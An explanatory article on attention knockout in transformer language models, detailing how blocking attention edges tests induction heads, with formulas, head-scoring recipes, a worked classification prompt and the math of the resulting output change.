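# Attention knockout as a test of the induction mechanism in language models

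## Attention heads, induction and the idea of a knockout

Attention knockout tests which internal lookups a language model's predictions depend on. A transformer language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Information about one token can reach the position of another only through attention heads. A head looks up information by giving a weight to each position it can access. In a knockout, the researcher sets some of these weights to zero, runs the model again and measures how much worse the prediction gets. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behavior by the computations of its parts.

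*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) introduced attention knockout to trace how models recall facts. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) applied it more narrowly, to induction heads. These heads attend to whatever followed earlier copies of the current token. They are a popular explanation for in-context learning, which is a model's ability to do a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Crosbie and Shutova blocked only this pattern of attention in the heads, then compared the drop in performance with the drop from removing the heads entirely.

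### What one attention head computes

A transformer keeps a vector at every token position, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector representing the token, and each component then adds its output to it. MLP layers, which are small feed-forward networks, work on one position at a time, while attention heads move information between positions. Llama-3-8B, one of the two models that Crosbie and Shutova tested, has 32 layers with 32 heads each.

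Take a query position $q$, the position that is looking, and the key positions $k$ that it looks at. Write $x_q$ and $x_k$ for the residual-stream vectors that the head reads there. The head's output at $q$ is

$$o_q = \Big(\sum_{k} A_{qk}\, x_k W_V\Big) W_O, \qquad A_{qk} = \operatorname{softmax}_k\!\left(\frac{(x_q W_Q)(x_k W_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}} + M_{qk}\right)$$

where the four $W$ matrices are the head's own learned parameters. The computation runs as follows.

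1. $W_Q$ turns the vector at $q$ into a query, and $W_K$ turns the vector at each $k$ into a key. The dot product of the two, divided by the square root of their length $d_h$, is the score of that pair of positions. Vectors that point the same way score high.
2. The causal mask $M_{qk}$ adds 0 to the score when $k$ is at or before $q$, and minus infinity when $k$ comes later. A model that has to predict the next token must not have access to it.
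3. The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total. The results, the weights $A_{qk}$, lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1 over all $k$. A score of minus infinity becomes a weight of exactly 0.
4. $W_V$ turns each $x_k$ into a value, the content on offer at that position. The head adds up the values in proportion to their weights.
5. The output projection $W_O$ maps this sum back to the width of the residual stream, and the model adds the result to the stream at $q$.

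Each weight $A_{qk}$ is an attention edge, a link in one head from one query position to one key position. (The formula leaves out the normalization of the inputs, and also position information, which Llama models supply by rotating queries and keys through an angle that depends on where the token stands.)

The softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to 1, even when no position holds anything useful. Suppose a query position can attend to seven positions, including itself. If one scores 4 and the other six score 0, the first gets a weight of about 0.90 and each of the others less than 0.02. If all seven score 0, each gets one seventh, and the head returns an average of all of them. Trained models get around this with attention sinks. Elhage and colleagues observed that heads with no match tend to put most of their weight on a default token, often the first, whose value vector is small,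 so the head adds almost nothing. An edge with a large attention weight can therefore carry very little information. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on passages from novels and found 60 percent of the total attention weight on sink tokens, a category that included the first 64 positions of each 2,048-token passage.

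Two features of this arithmetic make knockouts possible. The first is that each head adds its own output to the stream separately, so an experimenter can alter one head without changing the outputs of the others in that layer. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to the usual textbook description, in which an attention layer stacks the results of its heads and multiplies the stack by one large matrix. The second is that $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine where a head takes information from, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it takes and what it writes. An experimenter can therefore interfere with where a head reads from and leave $W_V$ and $W_O$ intact.

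### The induction circuit

Crosbie and Shutova illustrate induction with the sequence "vintage cars ... vintage". For example, the text "She collects vintage cars and repairs vintage" contains this sequence. If each word is one token, "vintage" is at positions 3 and 7 and "cars" is at position 4. An induction head at position 7 attends to position 4 and makes "cars" more probable as the next token.

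The head can't find position 4 by comparing token embeddings alone. If it simply matched identical tokens, it would go from the second "vintage" to the first and copy "vintage" instead of "cars". The embedding of "cars" also contains nothing that would match "vintage". According to *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), the mechanism takes two attention layers because the two tokens the head must match share no information at the start.

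A previous-token head in an earlier layer supplies the missing information. At every position, it attends to the position just before and writes what it finds there into the residual stream. The stream at position 4 then holds "cars" together with information about the preceding token, "vintage". In a later layer, the induction head's $W_K$ uses that information to form the key at position 4, and its $W_Q$ forms the query from the token at position 7, also "vintage". The query and key match, so the score is high and most of the attention weight goes to position 4. Researchers call this step prefix matching. In the next step, copying, $W_V$ and $W_O$ read "cars" at position 4 and write to position 7 a vector that raises the logit of "cars", the raw score that the model later turns into a probability.

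Elhage and colleagues worked out the induction mechanism from the parameters of a two-layer model without MLPs. They also gave the model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Learned patterns about which word follows which don't help with such text, but the heads still attended to the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, added an experiment that I think is more ingenious than the study of attention patterns.

 

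Ordinary one-layer models learn very little from context. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head could blend the key at a position with the key at the previous position, which makes a separate previous-token head unnecessary. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier in training than usual. This is good evidence that small models need the shifted key to learn in context, but weaker evidence about large models, as Olsson and colleagues concede.

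There is a second route to the same lookup. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of an earlier head that finds the previous copy of the current token and brings back its position. The induction head then moves that position forward by one. Models that keep position information out of the residual stream, as Llama models do, cannot use this route. The difference hardly matters for a knockout, because both routes end in the edge from the second "vintage" to "cars".

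### Exact and fuzzy matching

Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behavior on exact repetition. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token, and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to. Most in-context learning involves no such repetition. For example, when a prompt gives five labeled film reviews and asks for the label of a sixth, the sixth review is not a copy of any of the first five.

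They propose a "fuzzy" version of the rule to close the gap. Under the exact rule, if A was followed by B earlier in the text, the model predicts B when A appears again. Under the fuzzy rule, the model predicts B after A if the earlier text contained A\* followed by B\*, which only resemble A and B in the model's internal representation. If "antique cars" appeared earlier, for example, a fuzzy head at "vintage" might still attend to "cars". The attention formula allows this because dot products vary continuously, so similar vectors get similar scores. If earlier layers give an English word and its French equivalent similar vectors, the circuit that repeats a sentence could also help translate it.

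Olsson and colleagues looked for such heads in a model with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, and showed a few. While the model processes a sentence in one language, one of these heads attends to the words that come next in the same sentence in another language. It scores 0.85 on their prefix-matching measure for random tokens but only 0.20 on copying, and they guess that later layers have to finish the processing. Another head is active in an invented classification task, where each line, such as "March snake: 0" or "blue pear: 3", has a label that depends on whether it pairs a month or a color with an animal or a fruit. At the colon, this head puts about 65 percent of its attention on earlier lines of the correct category, often skipping lines that share a word but belong to another category.

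These are selected examples, and they show where heads attend but not what the model would lose without them, because Olsson and colleagues had no ablations (experiments that remove a component) for their full-scale models. Olsson and colleagues also say they cannot yet prove mechanistically that induction heads do this in general.

Later work complicates the idea that the same heads copy both single tokens and whole words. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) ranked the heads in four models, including Llama-3-8B, by how much they help copy the next random token and, separately, a whole multi-token word. The top heads in the two rankings barely overlapped. When the token-copying heads in Llama-2-7B were disabled, the model could no longer repeat nonsense but could still translate word lists. Disabling the word-copying heads made it worse at translating and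 at producing synonyms and antonyms, but did not affect verbatim copying. Results for Llama-3-8B were similar.

The two kinds of head also attend to different places. Before "windowpane", which Llama-2-7B splits into "window", "p" and "ane", the token copiers attend to "window" and the word copiers to "ane". A test that blocks only the token directly after a match would miss the word copiers' lookup. However, some heads attend to both places, and the separation weakens for words that are a single token.

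### Geva and colleagues' experiment

The name "knockout" comes from genetics, where researchers disable a gene to learn what it does. Geva and colleagues applied the idea to prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple". "Beats Music" is the subject and the remaining words express the relation. The model makes its prediction at the last position, so information about the subject and the relation has to reach that position, and only attention can move it there. Geva and colleagues wanted to know in which layers it arrives.

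They tested GPT-2 (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion), each on about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly. To block an edge, they used the same masking that hides future tokens. They set $M_{qk}$ to minus infinity, with $q$ the last position and $k$ a subject position, so that the softmax made the attention weight 0. They blocked the edge in every head at once across a window of neighboring layers (9 for GPT-2, 5 for GPT-J), and moved the window through the network. They then repeated the procedure for the non-subject positions and for the last position's attention to itself.

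Blocking the subject in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the predicted token by up to 60 percent in relative terms, for example from 0.5 to 0.2. Blocking the non-subject positions cut it by 35 to 45 percent, with the largest effect in earlier layers. Geva and colleagues concluded that information about the relation reaches the last position before information about the subject. A more detailed experiment in GPT-2 blocked all but one of the subject's tokens. The model usually still made the same prediction if the last subject token was left visible, but the prediction typically lost 50 to 100 percent of its probability if that token was blocked.

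The appendix qualifies the headline figure. Blocking attention to the first token harms predictions a lot whatever that token is, and in many prompts it belongs to the subject. When the first token is left visible, the largest effect of blocking the subject shrinks from 60 to 40 percent. The peaks remain, so the two-stage account still holds, but part of the original drop had little to do with the subject's meaning. Blocking an edge also increases the weight on the head's other edges, because the softmax redistributes the blocked edge's weight among them.

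Attention is blocked across a window of layers because information can get around a block in a single layer. If the last position cannot attend to the subject at layer 20, it may still get the same information at layer 18 or 22. In GPT-2, blocking the non-subject positions in one layer made no significant difference, while blocking them across wider windows caused clear damage. A block that covers too few layers can therefore make an important flow of information look unnecessary.

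*Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) reports the same late drop for subject tokens in GPT-2 and in two versions of Mamba, an architecture that replaces attention with a running state. However, *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) finds that factual recall in Qwen models is concentrated in the early attention layers, so the pattern does not hold for all models.

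It also matters whether the model knows the fact from training or has just read it in the prompt, and induction concerns the second case. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) describes a knockout on Qwen2.5-1.5B for facts stated in the prompt, such as a dog's name. Blocking attention from the answer position to the subject removed none of the prompt's benefit in any window of five layers. Blocking attention to the stated answer removed 0.59 of that benefit, but only in the last window. The critical edge leads to the token that the model has to repeat, as in induction.

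### From all heads to one lookup

A knockout in every head of a layer shows that information passes between two positions, but it does not identify the heads responsible or the rule that determines where they attend. Knowing that information passes is enough for many purposes, and *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) still blocks edges in every head, over windows of four layers. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) blocks edges between particular words in only a handful of heads, which an earlier search had picked out. Crosbie and Shutova also restrict the heads, but they choose the edges by a rule. In heads with high prefix-matching scores, they block the induction pattern, which is each token's attention to tokens that directly followed similar ones.

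The restriction is worth the effort because heads rarely do only one thing. In Oskin's count, the most common operation of the median head in Mistral-7B accounted for 23 percent of that head's attention outside the sinks, and the tokens that induction would pick out received 3.4 percent across all heads. Those figures come from novels, where exact repetition is rarer than in a prompt full of worked examples. A small share of attention can also have a large effect. Still, the figures make it risky to name a head after one operation and then attribute everything the head contributes to that operation.

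Function-vector heads, whose outputs encode which task the examples in a prompt demonstrate, also offer a rival explanation. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compared them with induction heads in twelve models and found no overlap between the top heads of each kind in seven models, and 5 to 15 percent overlap in the other five. Yet in most models the function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile of induction scores. A researcher who selects heads by induction score may therefore include some that help mainly by conveying the task.

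Removing a head that carries both the induction lookup and the task signal stops both, so a fall in accuracy doesn't show which one mattered. Crosbie and Shutova used a narrower test to examine whether a head matters because of the lookup or for some other reason. They blocked only the induction pattern, leaving the head's other attention edges open, and found that this often hurt performance nearly as much as removing the heads.

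## Choosing the heads and the edges to block

Knocking out the induction pattern requires a list of heads and, for each prompt, a list of edges to block in those heads. A poor choice of either can make a head that depends on induction look independent of it.

### The prefix-matching score

The prefix-matching score is the average attention that a head pays to the induction pattern on a repeated sequence of random tokens. Write $t_i$ for the token at position $i$. For a query position $q$, the induction pattern contains every key position whose preceding token equals the token at $q$:

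$$F(q) = \{\,k \le q : t_{k-1} = t_q\,\}$$

The head's score is then

$$\mathrm{PM} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\;\sum_{k \in F(q)} A_{qk}$$

where $Q$ contains the query positions from the second copy of the sequence onward. A head that gives all its attention to the tokens that followed earlier copies of the current token scores 1.

Crosbie and Shutova took their method for scoring heads from *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2023). They draw 50 random tokens, leaving out the 4 percent most common and least common ones, and repeat the sequence four times to get a 200-token input. Position 120, for example, holds the same token as positions 20 and 70, so a head's attention weights from position 120 to positions 21 and 71 count toward its score. They average each head's score over five random sequences.

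The score cannot be a plain average over single edges, although their description would also fit one and anyone reimplementing it could easily compute that instead. The 150 query positions in the last three copies have 300 such edges in total, and the weights at each position sum to at most 1. An average over edges therefore could not exceed 0.5, but some heads in Llama-3-8B score 0.98.

Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, used a longer input with fewer copies: 1,000 common tokens, repeated twice. Each query position then has only one earlier copy of its token, and the score reduces to

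$$\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{q=N+1}^{2N-1} A_{q,\,q-N+1}, \qquad N = 1000$$

The two recipes give very different numbers for closely related models. In Crosbie and Shutova's measurement, about 3 percent of the heads in Llama-3-8B score 0.3 or more. Bajaj and colleagues report a mean of 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B, with a standard deviation of 0.05, so a typical head in their measurement passes a threshold that few heads reach in the other. Input length doesn't explain the difference. A head that spread its attention evenly over all available positions would score about 0.016 on the 200-token input and about 0.0007 on the 2,000-token input, so chance alone should give lower scores on the longer input. Bajaj and colleagues do not discuss the difference. Until someone explains it, a cutoff such as 0.3 should be used only with the recipe that produced it, and ranking heads within one recipe is safer than using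 any absolute threshold.

Scores measured on one version of a model also may not hold for another. Bajaj and colleagues compared four models before and after instruction tuning, the extra training that makes a model follow requests. The scores hardly changed in Qwen2.5-7B but changed noticeably in the upper layers of Gemma-2-9B. The random tokens need to be chosen with care, because a model may process tokens that were rare in its training data in odd ways. Feucht and colleagues avoid such tokens by shuffling the tokens of a real document.

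### How many heads to take

Crosbie and Shutova selected the top 1 percent and the top 3 percent of heads by score. That is about 10 and 31 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B, and about 23 and 69 of the 2,304 heads in InternLM2-20B, which has 48 layers of 48 heads. They chose InternLM2-20B because it does well at finding a single fact in a long text, a task that resembles an induction lookup.

In Llama-3-8B, the cutoff for the top 3 percent of heads is a prefix-matching score of about 0.3. The larger group therefore includes both heads that do almost only prefix matching on repeated text and heads that spend up to 70 percent of their attention elsewhere, even on an input made for induction. The smaller group has fewer of these weaker heads, but it may leave enough other induction heads unblocked to keep the model's performance up. The experiments used both sizes, which is a sensible response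 to this trade-off.

The five highest-scoring heads in Llama-3-8B are in layers 2, 8, 15, 15 and 16, so a block confined to a few neighboring layers would miss some of them. The model also uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share the same keys and values. Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge that they don't know how this sharing affects the induction circuits. Each head can still be blocked separately because it has its own queries and therefore its own attention weights.

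*In-Context Learning Without Copying* (2025) describes the induction circuit in three steps: the work of the previous-token heads, prefix matching, and copying. The score measures only prefix matching, so a head could attend to the right token, write nothing useful, and still score just as high.

Crosbie and Shutova argue that prefix matching is enough to select the heads, based on Bansal and colleagues' results for OPT-66B. Few of the model's 4,608 heads had high prefix-matching scores, while many more had high copying scores. When Bansal and colleagues removed heads, starting with those that mattered least for 14 language tasks, the total copying score fell steadily from the start. The total prefix-matching score fell sharply only after they had removed 40 percent of the heads. Copying is therefore common even among heads that hardly matter for these tasks, and prefix matching is more selective.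 This is evidence that heads with high prefix-matching scores overlap with those that matter for the tasks, but Bansal and colleagues explicitly make no causal claim.

Bajaj and colleagues provide some causal evidence. Their prompt contained lists of 14 letters, each followed by an exact repetition, and the model had to repeat the last list. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct normally gave the correct next letter with a probability of 0.98. Removing its 50 highest-scoring heads lowered this to 0.28, while removing 50 random heads lowered it to 0.90. Results for the base version of the model were noisier, and removing 25 random heads did slightly more damage than removing the 25 highest-scoring ones. On balance, the score does find heads that matter for repeating a sequence in order, which is the task most similar to the one used to compute the score.

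### Why the score is only a proxy

The score is computed on exact repeats of random tokens, while the knockout concerns tokens that are only similar. A head could score close to 1 without connecting "grape" to "fig", and a head that does link one fruit to the next could score poorly because random tokens contain no such links. Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge that the score identifies heads only by their behavior, and that confirming a true induction head would require tracing its mechanism.

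A high score on one input also doesn't guarantee the matching prediction on another. In a separate experiment, Bajaj and colleagues gave models 500 words in random order and then repeated a single word from the middle of the list. An induction head should make the word that followed it in the list more probable. Base Llama-3.1-8B gave that word a probability of about 0.001, less than the 0.002 expected from guessing evenly among the 500 words, even though the model's average score was 0.34. The two results are compatible, because one repeated word is much weaker evidence of a pattern than a whole repeated list.

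The most serious omission is the word-copying heads, which Feucht and colleagues call concept induction heads. They found these heads with a causal test, using a prompt in which both halves contained the same random tokens followed by the same multi-token name, but the second half stopped after the name's first token. They recorded each head's output at the last random token before the name and inserted it into a run whose first half contained different tokens. If this raised the probability of the name's second token, the head was probably carrying the whole name, since a head that copied only the next token would not be expected to make the one after it more likely. To find token-copying heads, they ran the same procedure with random tokens in place of the name and measured the probability of the first of those tokens.

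In Llama-2-7B, the token-copying results correlated with attention to the next token at 0.63, a fair correlation that still leaves much of the variation in copying unexplained, even for exact repeats. The concept copiers' attention to the next token was at most about 0.20, so a ranking by prefix-matching score will tend to leave them out. This matters for a test with fruits and animals, where the match depends on meaning, as it does in the translation task that depends on these heads.

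A researcher can cover this gap by also ranking heads by Feucht and colleagues' last-token matching score. To compute it, the researcher repeats a multi-token word and measures each head's attention from the position just before the second copy to the final token of the first. The score's correlation with concept copying was 0.44, so it is a rougher guide to concept copying than the prefix-matching score is to token copying. In another model, OLMo-2-7B, some of the leading concept-copying heads had been good token copiers earlier in training, so the two groups are not sharply separate.

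Induction heads can differ in which earlier copy of the current token they use. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, repeated a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times and looked at induction heads in layer 15 of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Head 1 attended mostly to the latest repetition and head 6 to the first. Head 4 spread its attention over all the repetitions, as did head 7, which also attended to the tokens around the expected one.

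Attention in some of these heads depended on more than the current token. When Saanum and Schulz scrambled the third repetition, heads 4 and 7 almost stopped attending to it. Another prompt mixed three scrambled versions of the phrase, so that the same token had different successors in different versions. After the first few repetitions, head 7 attended mainly to successors from the version it was processing. These results are attention patterns without knockouts, and they come from only five heads in one small model, so they don't show how common each type is.

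The differences still affect how to score heads and block edges. The formula above adds up the attention to all earlier copies, so it gives heads 1, 4 and 6 full credit. These three heads are indistinguishable on an input with only two copies. A block that covers only the latest match would leave head 6 almost intact, so the blocked set has to include every earlier match. Even then, head 7 could still attend to the neighboring tokens.

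### A rule for the edges

On a task prompt, the blocked set replaces identity with similarity:

$$B = \{\,(q,k) : k < q \ \text{ and }\ t_{k-1} \sim t_q\,\}$$

The researcher blocks the edge from $q$ to $k$ if the token just before $k$ is similar to the token at $q$. The condition $k < q$ leaves every position free to attend to itself. The researcher has to choose what $\sim$ means. It may mean the same token, the same category of word (any fruit matches any other fruit) or the same role in the prompt (the first word of any example matches the first word of any other).

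Crosbie and Shutova chose which edges to block by the category of each token. In their main word task, examples that pair a fruit with an animal have the label "Foo", and examples that pair a piece of furniture with a profession have the label "Bar". Their rule stops each token from attending to any token that directly followed an earlier token of the same category, and it treats labels, newlines and colons as categories too. Matching only identical words would not have been enough, because in the two-label versions of the task no example shared a word with the query. For instance, "mango monkey" could not appear before "mango shark".

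The rule is based on attention patterns in the five highest-scoring heads of Llama-3-8B. In the top one, head 30 of layer 15, the final colon attended mainly to labels, especially to "Foo" when that was the correct answer. The token "ape", the second part of "grape", attended to tokens that had followed other fruits. Similar patterns appeared in other heads and samples, though not in all, and the attention to labels was clearest in later layers. These examples make the rule plausible for these heads, but they don't show that it covers everything the heads look up by similarity.

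Anyone who implements the block from the published formula should check the order of the indices. Crosbie and Shutova use the first index of the mask for the query position when they introduce attention, but the second when they describe the knockout. Taken literally, the knockout formula blocks attention only to future tokens, which the model cannot attend to anyway. Their text shows that they mean to stop the later position from attending to the earlier one.

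### A worked prompt

Take the prompt "grape shark: Foo / couch soldier: Bar / fig panda:", where each slash is a newline. If every word, colon and newline is one token, the prompt has 13 positions:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | grape | shark | : | Foo | newline | couch | soldier | : | Bar | newline | fig | panda | : |

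The category rule has no effect at positions 1 to 7 because none of these tokens has an earlier counterpart.

- The second colon (8) matches the first colon, so it loses access to "Foo".
- "Bar" (9) matches "Foo" as a label and loses the first newline.
- The second newline (10) matches the first and loses "couch".
- "fig" (11) matches "grape" and loses "shark".
- "panda" (12) matches "shark" and loses the first colon.
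- The final colon (13) matches both earlier colons and loses "Foo" and "Bar".

This makes 7 blocked edges out of the 91 that the causal mask allows. The other two meanings of similarity give different sets:

| Query position | Same token | Same category | Same role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, couch | none | none | shark |
| 7, soldier | none | none | first colon |
| 8, second colon | Foo | Foo | Foo |
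| 9, Bar | none | first newline | first newline |
| 10, second newline | couch | couch | couch |
| 11, fig | none | shark | shark, soldier |
| 12, panda | none | first colon | first and second colons |
| 13, final colon | Foo, Bar | Foo, Bar | Foo, Bar |
| Edges blocked | 4 | 7 | 11 |

The three rules agree on the final colon, where the model predicts the answer. All the colons are identical, so the match there is exact, and a head can attend more to "Foo" than to "Bar" only if the residual stream at the colon also contains information about the words before it. The rules ignore this difference and block both labels, so the head can't attend to any label in the prompt, whether it would have found the label by induction or in some other way.

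The choice matters more in the task with four labels, where a fruit may come before an animal or a profession and the label depends on the combination. There, "fig" can't attend to any of the animals or professions that followed fruits, and neither an animal nor a profession alone is enough to determine the label. The category rule also leaves some exact induction edges open. Crosbie and Shutova's prompts begin with an instruction that contains the words "classify each sequence" twice. At the second "classify", an ordinary induction head would attend to the first "each", but the categories they list don't cover the words of the instruction. The blocked set is therefore not the whole induction pattern, though this probably has little effect on the predicted label.

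### Letter sequences

Crosbie and Shutova also tested sequences of letters, such as "P L P L", labeled "Foo" because it repeats two letters, and "S I X P", labeled "Bar" because it doesn't. They applied the rule only to labels, newlines and colons, because letters have no categories like fruit or furniture and the task depends on how the letters are arranged in each sequence. The knockout stops a colon from attending to earlier labels, a label from attending to the newlines after earlier labels, and a newline from attending to the first letters of the sequences that followed earlier newlines.

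This leaves the most literal induction edges in the prompt unblocked. In "P L P L", the second P matches the first P exactly, so an induction head at the second P would attend to the first L. That lookup could well help the model notice the repetition. A knockout on letter sequences therefore tests mainly how the heads find labels and the starts of sequences, while a knockout on word pairs also tests how they link the words, so percentage drops in the two tasks are not directly comparable.

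If a researcher extended the rule to the letters, the condition $k < q$ would become important. In "V H H H", the token after the first H is the second H, so a rule without this condition would block the second H's attention to itself.

### Words of several tokens

The worked prompt assumes that each word is one token, but Llama-3-8B splits "grape" into "gr" and "ape". Crosbie and Shutova do not specify how their block handled such words. If the rule is applied token by token and both parts count as fruit, "ape" directly follows a fruit token, so the rule wrongly blocks the edge from "fig" to "ape" as well as the edge from "fig" to "shark". The edge to "ape" goes to the similar word itself, which is a different lookup from induction.

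It is safer to apply the rule to whole words and then translate it into tokens. The rule then blocks attention to every token of a word if the preceding word is similar to the word at the query position. For example, if "electrician" takes three tokens and follows "couch", the rule blocks attention from a later furniture word to all three, because token copiers tend to attend to the first token and concept copiers to the last. Feucht and colleagues also found that attention in some heads was spread along the word, so blocking only the first and last tokens may not be enough.

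A similar choice arises on the query side. The causal mask hides "ape" at "gr", so the model can't yet identify the word as "grape". A match based on meaning should therefore appear at the word's last token, and a narrow test blocks attention only from that token. Blocking attention from every token of the word is more thorough, but it may also interfere with whatever the head does at "gr". Token boundaries around punctuation also need checking, because some tokenizers merge a colon or a newline with adjacent characters.

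### Every query position or only the last

Crosbie and Shutova blocked the pattern at every query position. The alternative is to block it only at the final colon, where the model makes its prediction, just as Geva and colleagues blocked attention only from the last position. In the worked prompt, this reduces the number of blocked edges from seven to two. With ten examples, five of each kind, the category rule gives 195 edges, of which only 10 start at the final colon.

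The other 185 edges can still affect the answer. When "fig" attends to "shark", the head writes the result into the residual stream at "fig", and heads in later layers can carry it to the final colon. Lookups within the earlier examples can affect the answer in the same way, and might help the model work out that fruits go with animals. Blocking everywhere covers these indirect routes, but it cannot show which lookup mattered. Blocking only at the last position isolates the direct lookup of the labels, but it can miss the indirect routes. Using both versions is more informative than using either alone, because any extra damage from blocking everywhere must involve the earlier positions.

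### How much attention the blocked edges hold

Before running the knockout, a researcher should check how much the chosen heads use the chosen edges on the actual prompts. For one head and one query position, the share of attention on the blocked set is

$$s_q = \sum_{k:\,(q,k)\in B} A_{qk}$$

This share has the same form as the prefix-matching score, but it uses similarity instead of identity and the task prompt instead of random tokens. The two can differ greatly, because a head that scores 0.9 on random repeats may behave differently on a list of fruits. Crosbie and Shutova show attention patterns for their five top heads but don't report this share.

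Attention sinks can make the raw share misleading, because they take up much of the weight while contributing little. Feucht and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each weight by the length of the value vector at that position and rescaling the results to sum to 1:

$$\tilde{A}_{qk} = \frac{A_{qk}\,\lVert v_k \rVert}{\sum_j A_{qj}\,\lVert v_j \rVert}, \qquad v_k = x_k W_V$$

Suppose a head puts 90 percent of its attention on a sink, 8 percent on the blocked tokens and 2 percent on other tokens. The sink's value vector has length 0.05, and the other value vectors have length 1. The blocked tokens' raw share is 8 percent. Weighted by value-vector length, their share is $0.08 / (0.045 + 0.08 + 0.02)$, or about 55 percent. This correction is still approximate because it ignores the output projection $W_O$ and the direction of the vectors, which may partly cancel when the head adds them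 up.

Researchers should measure the share in the unmodified model, separately for each head and type of query position, since an average over the whole prompt could hide a head that uses the pattern only at the final colon. They could also use the share to choose the heads, which would include those that match by category and score poorly on random tokens. The selection prompts should then differ from the knockout prompts. Otherwise the list may favor heads that happened to attend to the blocked tokens in those examples.

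## Applying the block and what it does to the head's output

A researcher who has chosen the heads and the edges can apply the block with a small change to the attention computation. In each chosen head, the steps are:

1. Compute the score of every pair of positions as usual and add the causal mask.
2. Set the score to minus infinity for every pair $(q,k)$ in the blocked set $B$.
3. Apply the softmax. The blocked edges get a weight of exactly 0, and the other weights in the same row grow until they again sum to 1.
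4. Add up the values in proportion to the new weights and pass the sum through $W_O$.

For example, suppose a query position can attend to seven positions. The induction target scores 6, the first token scores 3 and the other five score 0. The target then gets a weight of 0.94, the first token 0.05, and the other five share 0.01. With the target blocked, the first token gets 0.80 and each of the other five 0.04. Every remaining weight grows by a factor of about 17, although the scores of those positions have not changed.

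Blocking attention edges doesn't change the head's parameters or any of the queries, keys and values in the first layer that contains a block. Later layers receive an altered residual stream, so their attention weights may change even on unblocked edges.

### The change in the output

Let $m$ be the share of attention that query position $q$ gives to the blocked edges in the unblocked head, the quantity $s_q$ above. Write $\bar v_B$ and $\bar v_R$ for the attention-weighted averages of the blocked and the remaining values:

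$$\bar v_B = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k:\,(q,k)\in B} A_{qk}\,v_k, \qquad \bar v_R = \frac{1}{1-m}\sum_{k:\,(q,k)\notin B} A_{qk}\,v_k$$

Before the block, the head's weighted sum is $m\bar v_B + (1-m)\bar v_R$. The softmax divides each exponentiated score by the total of its row. The block takes the fraction $m$ out of that total and leaves the remaining exponentiated scores as they were, so each remaining weight becomes $A_{qk}/(1-m)$ and the weighted sum becomes $\bar v_R$. The change is

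$$\bar v_R - \big[m\bar v_B + (1-m)\bar v_R\big] = m(\bar v_R - \bar v_B)$$

Since $W_O$ is linear, the same formula holds for what the head adds to the residual stream, with each average multiplied by $W_O$. It also holds in later layers, but there the share and the averages must be computed from the inputs as altered by the earlier blocks.

*SpargeAttention2* (2026), a paper on attention that skips most edges to save computation, derives the same result and splits it into two parts: the contribution of the dropped edges, $m\bar v_B$, and the effect of renormalization, which adds $m\bar v_R$ to the output.

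A knockout therefore removes one contribution and amplifies all the others by a factor of $1/(1-m)$, where $m$ is the blocked share of attention. A blocked share of 0.1 raises the rest by 11 percent, a share of 0.5 doubles it, and a share of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. This complicates the test because the knockout causes the most distortion in the heads that rely most on the induction pattern. When the input is repeated random tokens, the top head in Llama-3-8B puts 0.98 of its attention on the pattern. Blocking the pattern on that input would multiply the head's other contributions by about fifty.

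The formula also shows how a knockout can miss a lookup that the head uses. If the remaining tokens carry the same content as the blocked ones, $\bar v_R - \bar v_B$ is close to zero and the output barely changes, however large $m$ was.

### Value zeroing

Value zeroing removes the information passed along an edge but leaves the attention weights unchanged. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) proposed it as a measure of how much one token contributes to the representation of another, and tested it on encoder models, in which tokens can also attend to later ones. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) describes the procedure as setting the value vector of one context token at a time to zero, then measuring the cosine distance between the original and altered representations of a target word.

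Setting the value vector of "Foo" to zero is too broad an edit to compare with the knockout. It removes the token's contribution at every query position, including those the rule doesn't block. In a model with grouped-query attention, such as Llama-3-8B, several heads share that vector, so the edit can also affect heads outside the list. The researcher can avoid both problems by setting $A_{qk}$ to zero after the softmax, only for the chosen edges, without rescaling the rest of the row.

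The weighted sum is then $(1-m)\bar v_R$, a change of $-m\bar v_B$. The two interventions differ by $m\bar v_R$ because the knockout gives extra weight to the remaining tokens.

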